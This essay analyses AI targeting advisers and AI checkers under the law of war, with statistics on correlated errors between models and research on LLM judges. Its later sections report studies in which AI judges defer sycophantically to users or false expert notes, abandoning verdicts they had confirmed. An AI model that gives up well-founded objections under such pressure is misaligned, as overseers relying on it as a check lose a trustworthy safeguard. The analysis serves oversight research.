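Lawyers disagree about how much an AI system's approval can contribute to verification. Commanders already rely on radar tracks and analysts' reports that they can't check themselves, and nothing in Article 57 requires a human to perform each step. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary, cites the legal scholar Tim McFarland's view that no rule necessarily excludes some reliance on machines, but describes his permissive approach as outside the prevailing opinion. Some lawyers go further and read Article 57 as requiring an analysis that a machine might one day do as well as a person. The duty to do everything feasible may even require a commander to use an AI checker. It would be hard to defend leaving one switched off if it was available and had a record of catching misidentified clinics.

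Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that approving an AI-generated target is not the same as verifying it. Villar accepts software that displays information for people to assess, but objects when it combines data points into a finished target, because the person approving the target no longer sees the context that gave those data points their meaning. Villar gives the example of a civilian who takes part in fighting and loses protection from attack only while doing so. Whether that person is a lawful target at a given moment depends on what they are doing then, which a resemblance to known fighters doesn't establish.

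Villar's argument is strongest against software that scores people or buildings by correlation. It is weaker against a checker that shows the commander a dated photograph of ambulances outside the workshop, because the photograph restores some of the missing context. It is probably most defensible to treat an AI system's approval as evidence, weighted according to what the system examined and how well it has performed in tests. A commander could rely on it heavily in some cases, but the people who plan or decide on the attack still have the duty to verify.

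### Legal review before software goes into use

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States review their own weapons, and the article does not require them to publish the results.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review, but an AI adviser may not. One can argue that an adviser only supplies information, as a map does, and that a state could not review everything its officers consult. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view of what needs review. It argues that an adviser built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, and that one that influences how forces use their weapons is part of a method of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun add that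 states and experts have yet to address the question systematically, especially for components such as critical software.

The broader view fits the purpose of the article better, because an adviser that determines which buildings a force bombs can affect civilians more than a new type of bomb does. Unlike a map, such an adviser also ranks targets. It would be sensible to review software if staff routinely use its output to nominate, verify or prioritise targets, which would include most AI checkers. The review should also cover the adviser and the checker together, because each may look acceptable when the reviewer assumes that the other will catch its mistakes.

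Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say the duty to review arguably binds even states outside the Protocol, under customary law. They also say a review can go out of date. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its users later adapted it for targeting. In their view, such a change can call for a new review. Retraining a model can also call for one. The Cove therefore proposes that Australia review AI advisers again whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model.

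The test data in even a thorough review cannot cover every battlefield, and a system that passes may still be misused. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel, two AI advisers that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36. They think the main problem was how Israeli forces used the systems, particularly the speed and volume of targeting.

### Individual criminal liability

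Article 85 makes attacking civilians a grave breach of the Protocol, and therefore a war crime, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. For an indiscriminate attack, a prosecutor must also show that the accused knew it would cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers often read "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but carelessness is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them.

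Even if a prosecutor can prove that the building was a clinic and that a particular officer ordered the strike, the mental element is still a serious obstacle. An officer who honestly believed the building was a workshop did not wilfully attack a clinic, and a high score from the adviser and the lack of a warning from the checker both support that belief. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor might have to show that the officer had seen test results in which the adviser often failed to detect that a building's use had changed. This gives officers a reason not to ask for the test results, although some courts treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

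AI can also make a prosecution easier. If the checker objected that ambulances were parked outside, and the officer opened the objection and dismissed it, the log would be better evidence than two analysts' incomplete memories of a conversation. It would be weaker evidence if the officer had also dismissed dozens of trivial warnings that day.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) discusses who should be held accountable when an AI adviser labels a hospital a command centre. The commander trusts a recommendation rated nearly certain while under pressure, the analyst has never had access to the millions of data points behind it, and the programmer wrote the algorithm months or years earlier. A criminal court must find the required mental element in at least one of these people and can't combine what the three of them knew. A strike can therefore be a serious institutional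 failure without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

### Command responsibility

Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. Holding a superior responsible requires proof of the command relationship, the breach, what the superior knew or had information about, and the failure to act.

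AI advice makes the breach harder to identify. Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under a commander's control, so a mistake by an AI adviser is not a breach by a subordinate, and someone still has to identify a person who did wrong. If the approving officer lacked the intent for a war crime, a criminal case against the superior may also fail, because international courts normally require an underlying crime. But Article 86 refers to breaches and allows for disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. An officer who approves nominations without opening the images may breach the duty to verify without committing a war crime, and a superior who tolerates this could face discipline.

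It may now be easier to prove what superiors knew. Software can record how long officers spend on each approval, which images they open and how often they override the checker. A general who receives a monthly summary showing approvals after 20 seconds has information that ought to prompt questions. The Cove proposes that units record, after each strike an AI adviser recommended, the model, its confidence score, any warnings about its training data and the evidence used for verification. Higher headquarters would then review these records together. This would make it harder for superiors to claim ignorance, and could reveal patterns that no single unit would notice, such as the same adviser mistaking three clinics for workshops in three different districts.

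### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual has committed a crime. Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A claimant has to show that the act belongs to the state and that it broke a rule. Showing that the act belongs to the state is straightforward as long as soldiers choose to use the AI adviser and carry out the strike, and the state can't escape responsibility by blaming the software.

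Showing that the strike broke a rule is harder. A reasonable mistake after proper verification may not violate Article 57, so the claimant needs to know what the staff could have checked and didn't. That evidence is usually secret. With an AI adviser, it may also be scattered among the supplier, the unit that provided the data and the headquarters that set the thresholds. Even the state may be unable to work out why the adviser recommended the strike if it has replaced the model without keeping a copy.

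The Protocol also created a 15-member International Fact-Finding Commission to look into alleged serious violations. It can act only if the states concerned have accepted its authority or agree to the inquiry. It can't publish its findings unless all parties to the conflict ask it to, and the clinic's patients would have no right to see them.

### Military discipline

Article 43 requires armed forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Discipline can deal with carelessness that falls short of a crime, and depending on national rules, a superior may need to prove only that an officer disobeyed an order or neglected a duty. Discipline is therefore the most realistic way to hold an individual accountable for approving the workshop strike without looking at the pictures.

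But an officer can be disciplined only for breaching a clear duty. If the unit's procedure permits approval whenever the adviser and the checker agree, an officer who approves on that basis has followed it, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it. A better procedure would specify what the officer must inspect and what to do when time runs out. Discipline also leaves the judgement to the organisation that bought the software and set the pace of work, and that organisation has an interest in blaming one officer or nobody.

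### The supplier's liability

The duties in Article 57 fall on people who plan or decide on attacks, which usually excludes a company that sold the software. An employee could be criminally liable for helping to commit a war crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the crime took place, that the employee contributed to it and, depending on the court, that the employee knew about it or intended to assist it. Selling a flawed AI adviser to a lawful customer would rarely meet these requirements.

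Victims may instead bring a civil claim under national law, where they must typically prove that the product was defective and caused their injuries. The supplier of the AI adviser could reply that the adviser worked as specified and that the staff gave it a three-year-old file. The staff could reply that the adviser should have shown the file's age. The victims would have a better case if the same company sold both the adviser and the checker and advertised the checker as independent although both used the same model.

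Victims and their families might never get to argue a claim against a supplier in court. In 1988 a US warship, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because US law bars such suits over combat in wartime. The armed forces may have a stronger claim against a supplier, but only if the contract gives them one and they choose to use it.

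### Whether the existing law is enough

One view is that the law needs enforcement more than new rules. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verification and proportionality whatever technology they use, and that nobody can outsource these duties. They want armed forces to build legal requirements into AI systems from the planning stage and to reject systems that can't support lawful use. Blanchard and Bruun point out that measures already discussed for autonomous weapons would also help with AI advisers. These measures include audit trails, a clear chain of command and ways to investigate harmful incidents.

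Others think that human approval hides the problem. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI advisers can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions of legal importance. Villar argues that armed forces gain public acceptance for AI advisers by pointing to the person who approves each target, which suggests a degree of care that may not exist. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the law itself can turn the person who gives final approval into something like a moral crumple zone. It proposes that operators be able to explain a recommendation and the system's weaknesses, have enough time to assess the recommendation, and remain free to reject it.

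These positions are closer than they look, because the existing rules already prohibit a process in which officers approve targets without feasible checks. A new treaty banning rubber stamps would therefore add little to the duty itself. But a careless approval and a careful one can leave the same log entry, such as "target nominated, no objection, approved". More detailed rules could require armed forces to record what the approving officer saw, what the checker examined and what further checks were possible, and to preserve the version of the software they used. An investigator could then tell whether anyone had looked at a recent photograph of the workshop.

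## How often two systems make the same mistake

When an AI adviser nominates a target and an AI checker does not object, either both are right or both are wrong. How often both are wrong depends on how many mistakes each system makes and how often they make them about the same sites. A standard formula relates these quantities, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of language models that judge the same claims.

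### The false agreement rate

Suppose both systems examine the same large set of civilian sites. The claim that a site is a military target is false every time, so a system makes a mistake whenever it accepts the claim. The checker accepts it by staying silent. Let p₁ be the share of sites that the adviser wrongly accepts, p₂ the share that the checker wrongly accepts, and r the error correlation. The false agreement rate, FA, is the share of sites that both wrongly accept:

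FA = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from scoring each system 1 for every site it wrongly accepts and 0 for every site it correctly rejects. The adviser's average score is p₁ and the checker's is p₂. The product of the two scores for a site is 1 only if both systems got it wrong, so the average product is FA. The covariance of the scores is the average product minus the product of the averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Solving for FA gives the formula.

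The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. The second term is the overlap beyond chance. It shrinks as error rates fall towards zero, because there are fewer mistakes that could overlap.

Suppose each system wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 civilian sites, or 10%. If the errors are independent, both systems accept 0.1 × 0.1 of the sites, which is 10. If r is 0.3, the second term adds 27, for a total of 37. If the errors are identical, r is 1 and both systems accept the same 100 sites.

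With r at 0.3, the checker misses 10% of civilian sites in general but 37% of those the adviser got wrong. The second figure matters because a civilian site is nominated only if the adviser gets it wrong. An r of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine AI judges.

The error rates also limit how large or small FA can be. Two systems can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If the adviser wrongly accepts 10% of the sites and the checker 5%, both wrongly accept at most 50 sites in 1,000, compared with 5 if their errors are independent. The value of r then can't exceed about 0.69, because the checker avoids at least half of the adviser's errors. An r of 0.69 would mean that the checker catches as few of the adviser's errors as its own accuracy allows.

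The lowest possible rate of shared mistakes is zero unless p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1. Two systems that each accept 60% of civilian sites must both accept at least 20% of them, however differently the systems work. Gorbett and colleagues found this kind of overlap among language models that tended to answer yes regardless of the claim.

### A more accurate checker or a more different one

Suppose the staff can make only one improvement to the pair that shares 37 errors. Halving the checker's error rate to 5%, with r still at 0.3, leaves about 25 shared errors. Keeping the error rate at 10% and cutting r to 0.2 leaves 28. With the error rate at 10%, r would have to fall to about 0.16 to match the result of halving the error rate.

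A different checker may also be less accurate. If the staff buys from another company and r falls to 0.2, but the new checker wrongly accepts 15% of civilian sites, the two systems share about 36 errors and the staff gains almost nothing. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement.

A more accurate checker may also catch no more of the adviser's mistakes, because r can rise as the checker improves. The original checker makes 100 errors, 37 shared with the adviser and 63 alone. If a new version corrects 50 of those 63, the supplier can truthfully advertise half the error rate, but both systems still accept the same 37 civilian sites, and r rises to about 0.49. A buyer should therefore ask how often the checker catches the adviser's mistakes, as well as how accurate it is overall.

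### What makes errors overlap

Two systems developed independently can still make the same mistakes, because some sites are harder to judge than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 civilian sites are easy, and each system wrongly accepts 5% of them. The other 100 are hard, perhaps clinics in former military buildings, and each system wrongly accepts 55% of those. Each system's overall error rate is still 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both systems wrongly accept about 2 of the easy sites and 30 of the hard ones, more than three times the 10 expected if errors were independent across all the sites.

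In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved a general result about programs that developers write separately. If an engineer picks some of these programs at random, their failures are independent on average only when practically every input is equally hard. The more the difficulty varies between inputs, the more often the programs fail together.

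In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a simplified missile-defence problem. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements.

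These programmers had the same specification but worked separately. An AI adviser and an AI checker may have much more in common, including training images that lead both to mistake a clinic's aerial for a militia antenna. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Buying the two best models may therefore raise r, though they could still make the same mistake less often because each makes fewer mistakes.

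A shared objective can have a similar effect. Suppose the developer trains both systems with a far larger penalty for missing a rocket launcher than for wrongly accepting a clinic as a target. Both will tend to accept ambiguous buildings, so both error rates rise and the errors fall on the same sites. The developer could train the checker with the opposite penalties, but it would then object to more genuine targets.

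The same people may also write both sets of instructions. If a staff's list of signs of military use includes aerials and frequent vehicle traffic, a busy clinic may meet the description, and rewording the list for the checker won't change that. Knight and Leveson similarly criticised an earlier experiment because one person had written its separate specifications in three different languages, so they were independent only in syntax. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product data for online shops, found that a new prompt added little compared with a new model family.

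### Why a checker can't find errors in the only database it reads

A checker that has only the workshop's three-year-old file can't detect that the building has become a clinic, because the file is the same either way. It could flag the file for its age, but it would then flag every equally old file, including the accurate ones. It can catch typing errors and contradictory entries, but it can't tell which of the consistent entries are out of date.

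Suppose the database wrongly lists 50 of the 1,000 civilian sites as military. A checker that reads every file perfectly and relies on it will accept all 50, and so will an adviser that uses the same files. Adding ten more such checkers would still leave all 50 errors. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that when all jurors see the same evidence, the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. Older results imply that a majority of competent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, but they assume that the jurors are independent.

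AI review of computer code has the same weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification checks the code against itself rather than against what it was meant to do.

In May 1999, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after human reviewers missed a targeting error. The bombing killed three journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away, which an intelligence officer had tried to locate by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the military's databases still placed the embassy at its old address across the city. Staff had not built the list of protected buildings independently of the target database, so both contained the old address.

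Reviewers at the US military's European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates analysts had already entered in the database. The State Department called this a "circular process" that could not uncover the original error. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, testified in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the nomination was reviewed at three CIA meetings, but no one questioned how the officer had located the building. Later reviewers assumed the location was accurate.

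The embassy's correct address was in the phone book. One intelligence officer, who had learned of the nomination by chance, doubted the target because he remembered seeing years earlier that the procurement headquarters was a block away. His memory was a useful check because it didn't come from the database. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing, but his concern never reached anyone senior enough to stop it.

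### How many objections are right

A checker also wrongly flags some genuine military targets. Suppose a staff has 1,000 nominations, 20 of which are civilian sites. The checker catches 80% of the civilian sites, or 16, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. About three in four of the 65 flags are therefore false alarms, even though the checker is right about 95% of the genuine targets, because genuine targets far outnumber civilian sites.

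These flags are still worth investigating. A flagged nomination has a 25% chance of being civilian, compared with 2% before the check, and only 4 of the 935 unflagged nominations are civilian. But an officer with time to investigate only 10 flags, picked at random, can expect to find two or three of the civilian sites. A more sensitive setting might catch 18 of the 20 but wrongly flag 15% of the genuine targets. The staff would receive 165 flags, and only about one in nine would be right.

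The 80% catch rate has to come from tests on the adviser's own mistakes, because every civilian site among the nominations is there by mistake. The checker in the earlier example rejects 90% of civilian sites in general but only 63% of those the adviser has wrongly accepted, so it would catch about 13 of the 20 civilian sites nominated here.

### A person who treats agreement as confirmation

Suppose an officer approves every site that both systems accept. There are 1,000 civilian sites and 1,000 military ones, and each system judges 90% of each group correctly. If the systems' errors are independent, both accept 810 military sites and 10 civilian ones, so one in 82 approved targets is civilian. This matches a general formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3 within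 each group, both accept 837 military sites and 37 civilian ones, so one in 24 approved targets is civilian. An officer who assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of more than three. The officer can't detect this from the verdicts alone because, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong.

An officer with separate evidence and a 10% error rate independent of both systems would let through only about 4 of the 37. But an officer who only reads the same folder the two systems used may add little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "correlation neglect", in which a person treats their own information and an AI system's as independent when they overlap, and so counts some of the evidence twice.

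Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found a similar mistake in experiments on people reading the news. Participants read one article predicting that Japan's economy would not continue to improve, and either one or four articles predicting that it would. Compared with one favourable article, four that cited different experts raised confidence in the favourable view by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Four that all cited the same expert raised it by 13 points, even though participants were good at recalling whom the articles had cited. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The result was much the same when the texts were attributed to students with no expertise, which suggests that participants were not simply treating the journalists' choice of the same expert as a sign that the expert was good.

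People may also read too much into agreement inside a single AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined one assessment of photographs with another of technical specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Neither experiment involved officers or weapons, but a display with two green ticks could easily lead officers to make the same mistake.

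### What the formula leaves out

A single value of r averages over many sites. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could describe how often two systems fail together, because the chance of this probably varies from one input to another. An adviser and a checker could have a low r overall and still both miss nearly every clinic in a former military building. A staff should therefore measure shared errors separately for the kinds of site it worries about most, although it may have few examples of each.

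The formula also reduces each judgement to accepting or rejecting a claim. Goel and colleagues point out that an ordinary error correlation doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If the adviser calls a clinic a workshop and the checker calls it a barracks, the formula counts a false agreement, but an officer who compared the two descriptions would notice that they differ.

Gorbett and colleagues tested models that judged the same fixed claims separately. They did not test a checker that reads the adviser's reasoning before judging it, which may share more of the adviser's errors. The formula also doesn't account for time or deception. A militia that learns what both systems look for could move into buildings that both treat as civilian, or make a civilian building look military, and error rates measured earlier would no longer apply. The formula also ignores how many people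 an error endangers, so misjudging an empty school counts the same as misjudging a full hospital.

Finally, measuring p₁, p₂ or r requires knowing which sites are really civilian, and in a war the staff often doesn't know. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution, asking both systems about pairs of opposite claims, such as "this building is in military use" and "this building is not in military use". If both systems accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows what the building is. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the false agreement rate. But if both systems say a clinic is in military use and reject the opposite claim, the test can't distinguish their shared error from a correct answer.

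## Tests of language models as checkers and targeting advisers

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure shared errors, so they mostly use questions with known answers, such as quiz questions or whether one sentence follows from another. They then count how often language models get the same questions wrong. The closest civilian equivalent of an AI checker is a model that grades another model's work, which researchers call a judge.

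### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, whether one text follows from another, and whether a film review is positive.

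When the models answered yes or no, an average pair accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes to everything, and adjusting for that tendency lowered the rate to 13.3%. The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the rate fell to 9.1%. This was because the probes made fewer mistakes. Their errors were about as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers).

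Agreement between the two models in a pair was a much more reliable sign that a claim was true on some datasets than on others. Half of the claims were false. On the simple facts, fewer than 3% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but on three of the other datasets the figure was between 8% and 37%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, pairing models from different families, using probes rather than written answers. Errors were less correlated across families than within them, but false agreement barely changed. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

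The benefit was so small because a lower correlation doesn't reduce the part of false agreement that is due to chance. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, the part due to correlation was 4.9% for same-family pairs and 3.8% for cross-family pairs with the first type of probe, while the part due to chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The total was therefore about one percentage point lower for cross-family pairs. With the second type of probe, the total didn't fall.

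False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A staff choosing an AI checker would therefore learn much more from testing it together with the AI adviser than from finding out which company made it.

Reviewers can find some of the remaining shared errors by looking at how confident the models were. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. A staff with time to re-examine one nomination in ten could use a similar ranking to choose which ones to check, but would miss the mistakes that both systems made confidently.

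### Judges that favour similar models

Models from different families can also resemble each other. Goel and colleagues gave nine judge models the answers that 39 models had written to thousands of difficult questions. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct without an answer key. The researchers separately measured how much more each model's mistakes overlapped with the judge's than would be expected from their accuracy alone.

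Judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accuracy explains part of this, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. But the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

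*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* explains how this kind of inflation can happen without favouritism. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it can't give credit for correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An AI checker weaker than the adviser could therefore object to some of the adviser's better nominations while accepting the mistakes they share.

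The same paper examined how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. An officer who compares the two systems' descriptions of a building to catch errors should therefore expect that, when both are wrong, they will often give the same wrong description.

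Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In that study, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues also found that the more accurate models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't establish the cause. If the trend continues, the errors that better models still make will be harder for a second model to catch.

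### What a panel of nine judges adds

If one checker isn't independent enough, a staff might try using several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task is a little like checking whether a report supports a conclusion. The researcher used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority's label as the right answer.

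A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6.

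The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But a staff without test data couldn't simply use the best judge, because identifying it requires knowing the right answers. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers when at least one judge disagreed, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

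Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the average correlation to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the question or changing the order of the possible answers made almost no difference.

Some of the disagreement between the models and the human majority may reflect ambiguous sentences rather than mistakes. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the model judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. On the same three datasets, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six. The estimate for people is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that adding an analyst may help more than adding a model.

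### Checkers that take over their unit's beliefs

The models in these experiments judged claims without being told what anyone else thought. A model working as a checker in a targeting staff would usually be told, because the staff writes its instructions. Those instructions might mention, for example, that analysts have confirmed that a building is a militia workshop.

Language models often agree with a user's mistaken belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users told models from seven families what they believed the answer was. When the belief was wrong, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the family.

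The problem seems to be worse when the model is unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared answers before and after a user stated a wrong belief. Without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's wrong one, the highest rate among the three models. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong one. A checker looking at a three-year-old file on the workshop ought to be uncertain, and that is when the staff's opinion could influence it most.

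A model's confidence in an answer doesn't reliably keep it from backing down either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version later trained as an assistant sometimes did. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An officer who replies "no, it's a workshop" might therefore talk a checker out of a well-founded objection.

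A wrong suggestion can do more harm when it comes with a justification. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions in three ways, and average performance fell by 7%, 11% and 34%. Some of the strongest models became highly vulnerable when a model had written a misleading justification for the wrong answer. An AI checker that reads the adviser's explanation before the evidence would face a similar risk.

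#### When the checker can look for itself

These models had nothing to consult, which may limit what their results show about a checker that could open the database and look at new images. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could examine the evidence themselves. The judges had to decide whether another AI system had completed a task, such as moving records from one database to another. They could run code, query the database and open the files. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with a false note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

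In tests of four judges on five datasets, the note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed both with and without the note that all 200 records had moved successfully, but with the note it still marked the work as a failure. The two Claude models made this kind of error in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, investigating and reaching the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert. They also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, while the two open-weight judges did so less often.

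The note's effect depended heavily on its wording. A note that asserted a conclusion had far more effect than one that asked the judge to check for a problem. Claims also had more effect when they were attributed to an expert rather than an earlier AI judge, and when they used "definitely" rather than "might". But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

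On four of the five datasets, notes claiming that the work had failed did more damage than notes claiming that it had succeeded. The exception was a dataset of software repairs, where false claims of success did more damage. The overall pattern is mildly reassuring for targeting, where the main danger is that a checker wrongly approves a nomination because the staff vouches for it.

Earlier scores can also influence a language model acting as a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate texts and sometimes showed them a randomly chosen low score, supposedly from an earlier review. Seven of the eight gave lower ratings when they saw it. In a further test on a company's data, showing an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label. An AI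 adviser's confidence score could affect a checker in much the same way.

#### Why a deferential checker can look accurate

These experiments deliberately used false beliefs. A competent staff is usually right, so a checker that defers to it will usually be right too, which can make the deference hard to detect in test results.

In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations that include 20 civilian sites, the checker caught 16 of the sites but wrongly flagged 49 genuine targets. Counting the four sites it missed, it made 53 mistakes and judged 94.7% of the nominations correctly. A checker that always agreed with the staff would be useless because it would miss all 20 civilian sites, yet it would judge 98% of the nominations correctly because it would flag no genuine targets. If the first checker dropped 40% of its correct objections in response to the staff's note, the worst rate Brown and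 colleagues found, it would catch about 10 civilian sites instead of 16. Its overall accuracy might still go up, because the note would also reduce false alarms.

#### Instructions to be sceptical

Telling the checker to ignore the staff's opinion has not worked very well. In the study of Chinese models, an instruction not to defer to the user did not improve accuracy for DeepSeek or Doubao. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its overall effect on ratings, although the warning did improve accuracy on the company's data. The simple remedies that Brown and colleagues tried prevented some harmful reversals but also made judges discard notes that would have corrected a mistake.

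Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users largely because they update on whatever information they receive, rather than because they are trying to please. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. A staff therefore can't expect to fix a deferential checker by telling it that the report will go to an inspector.

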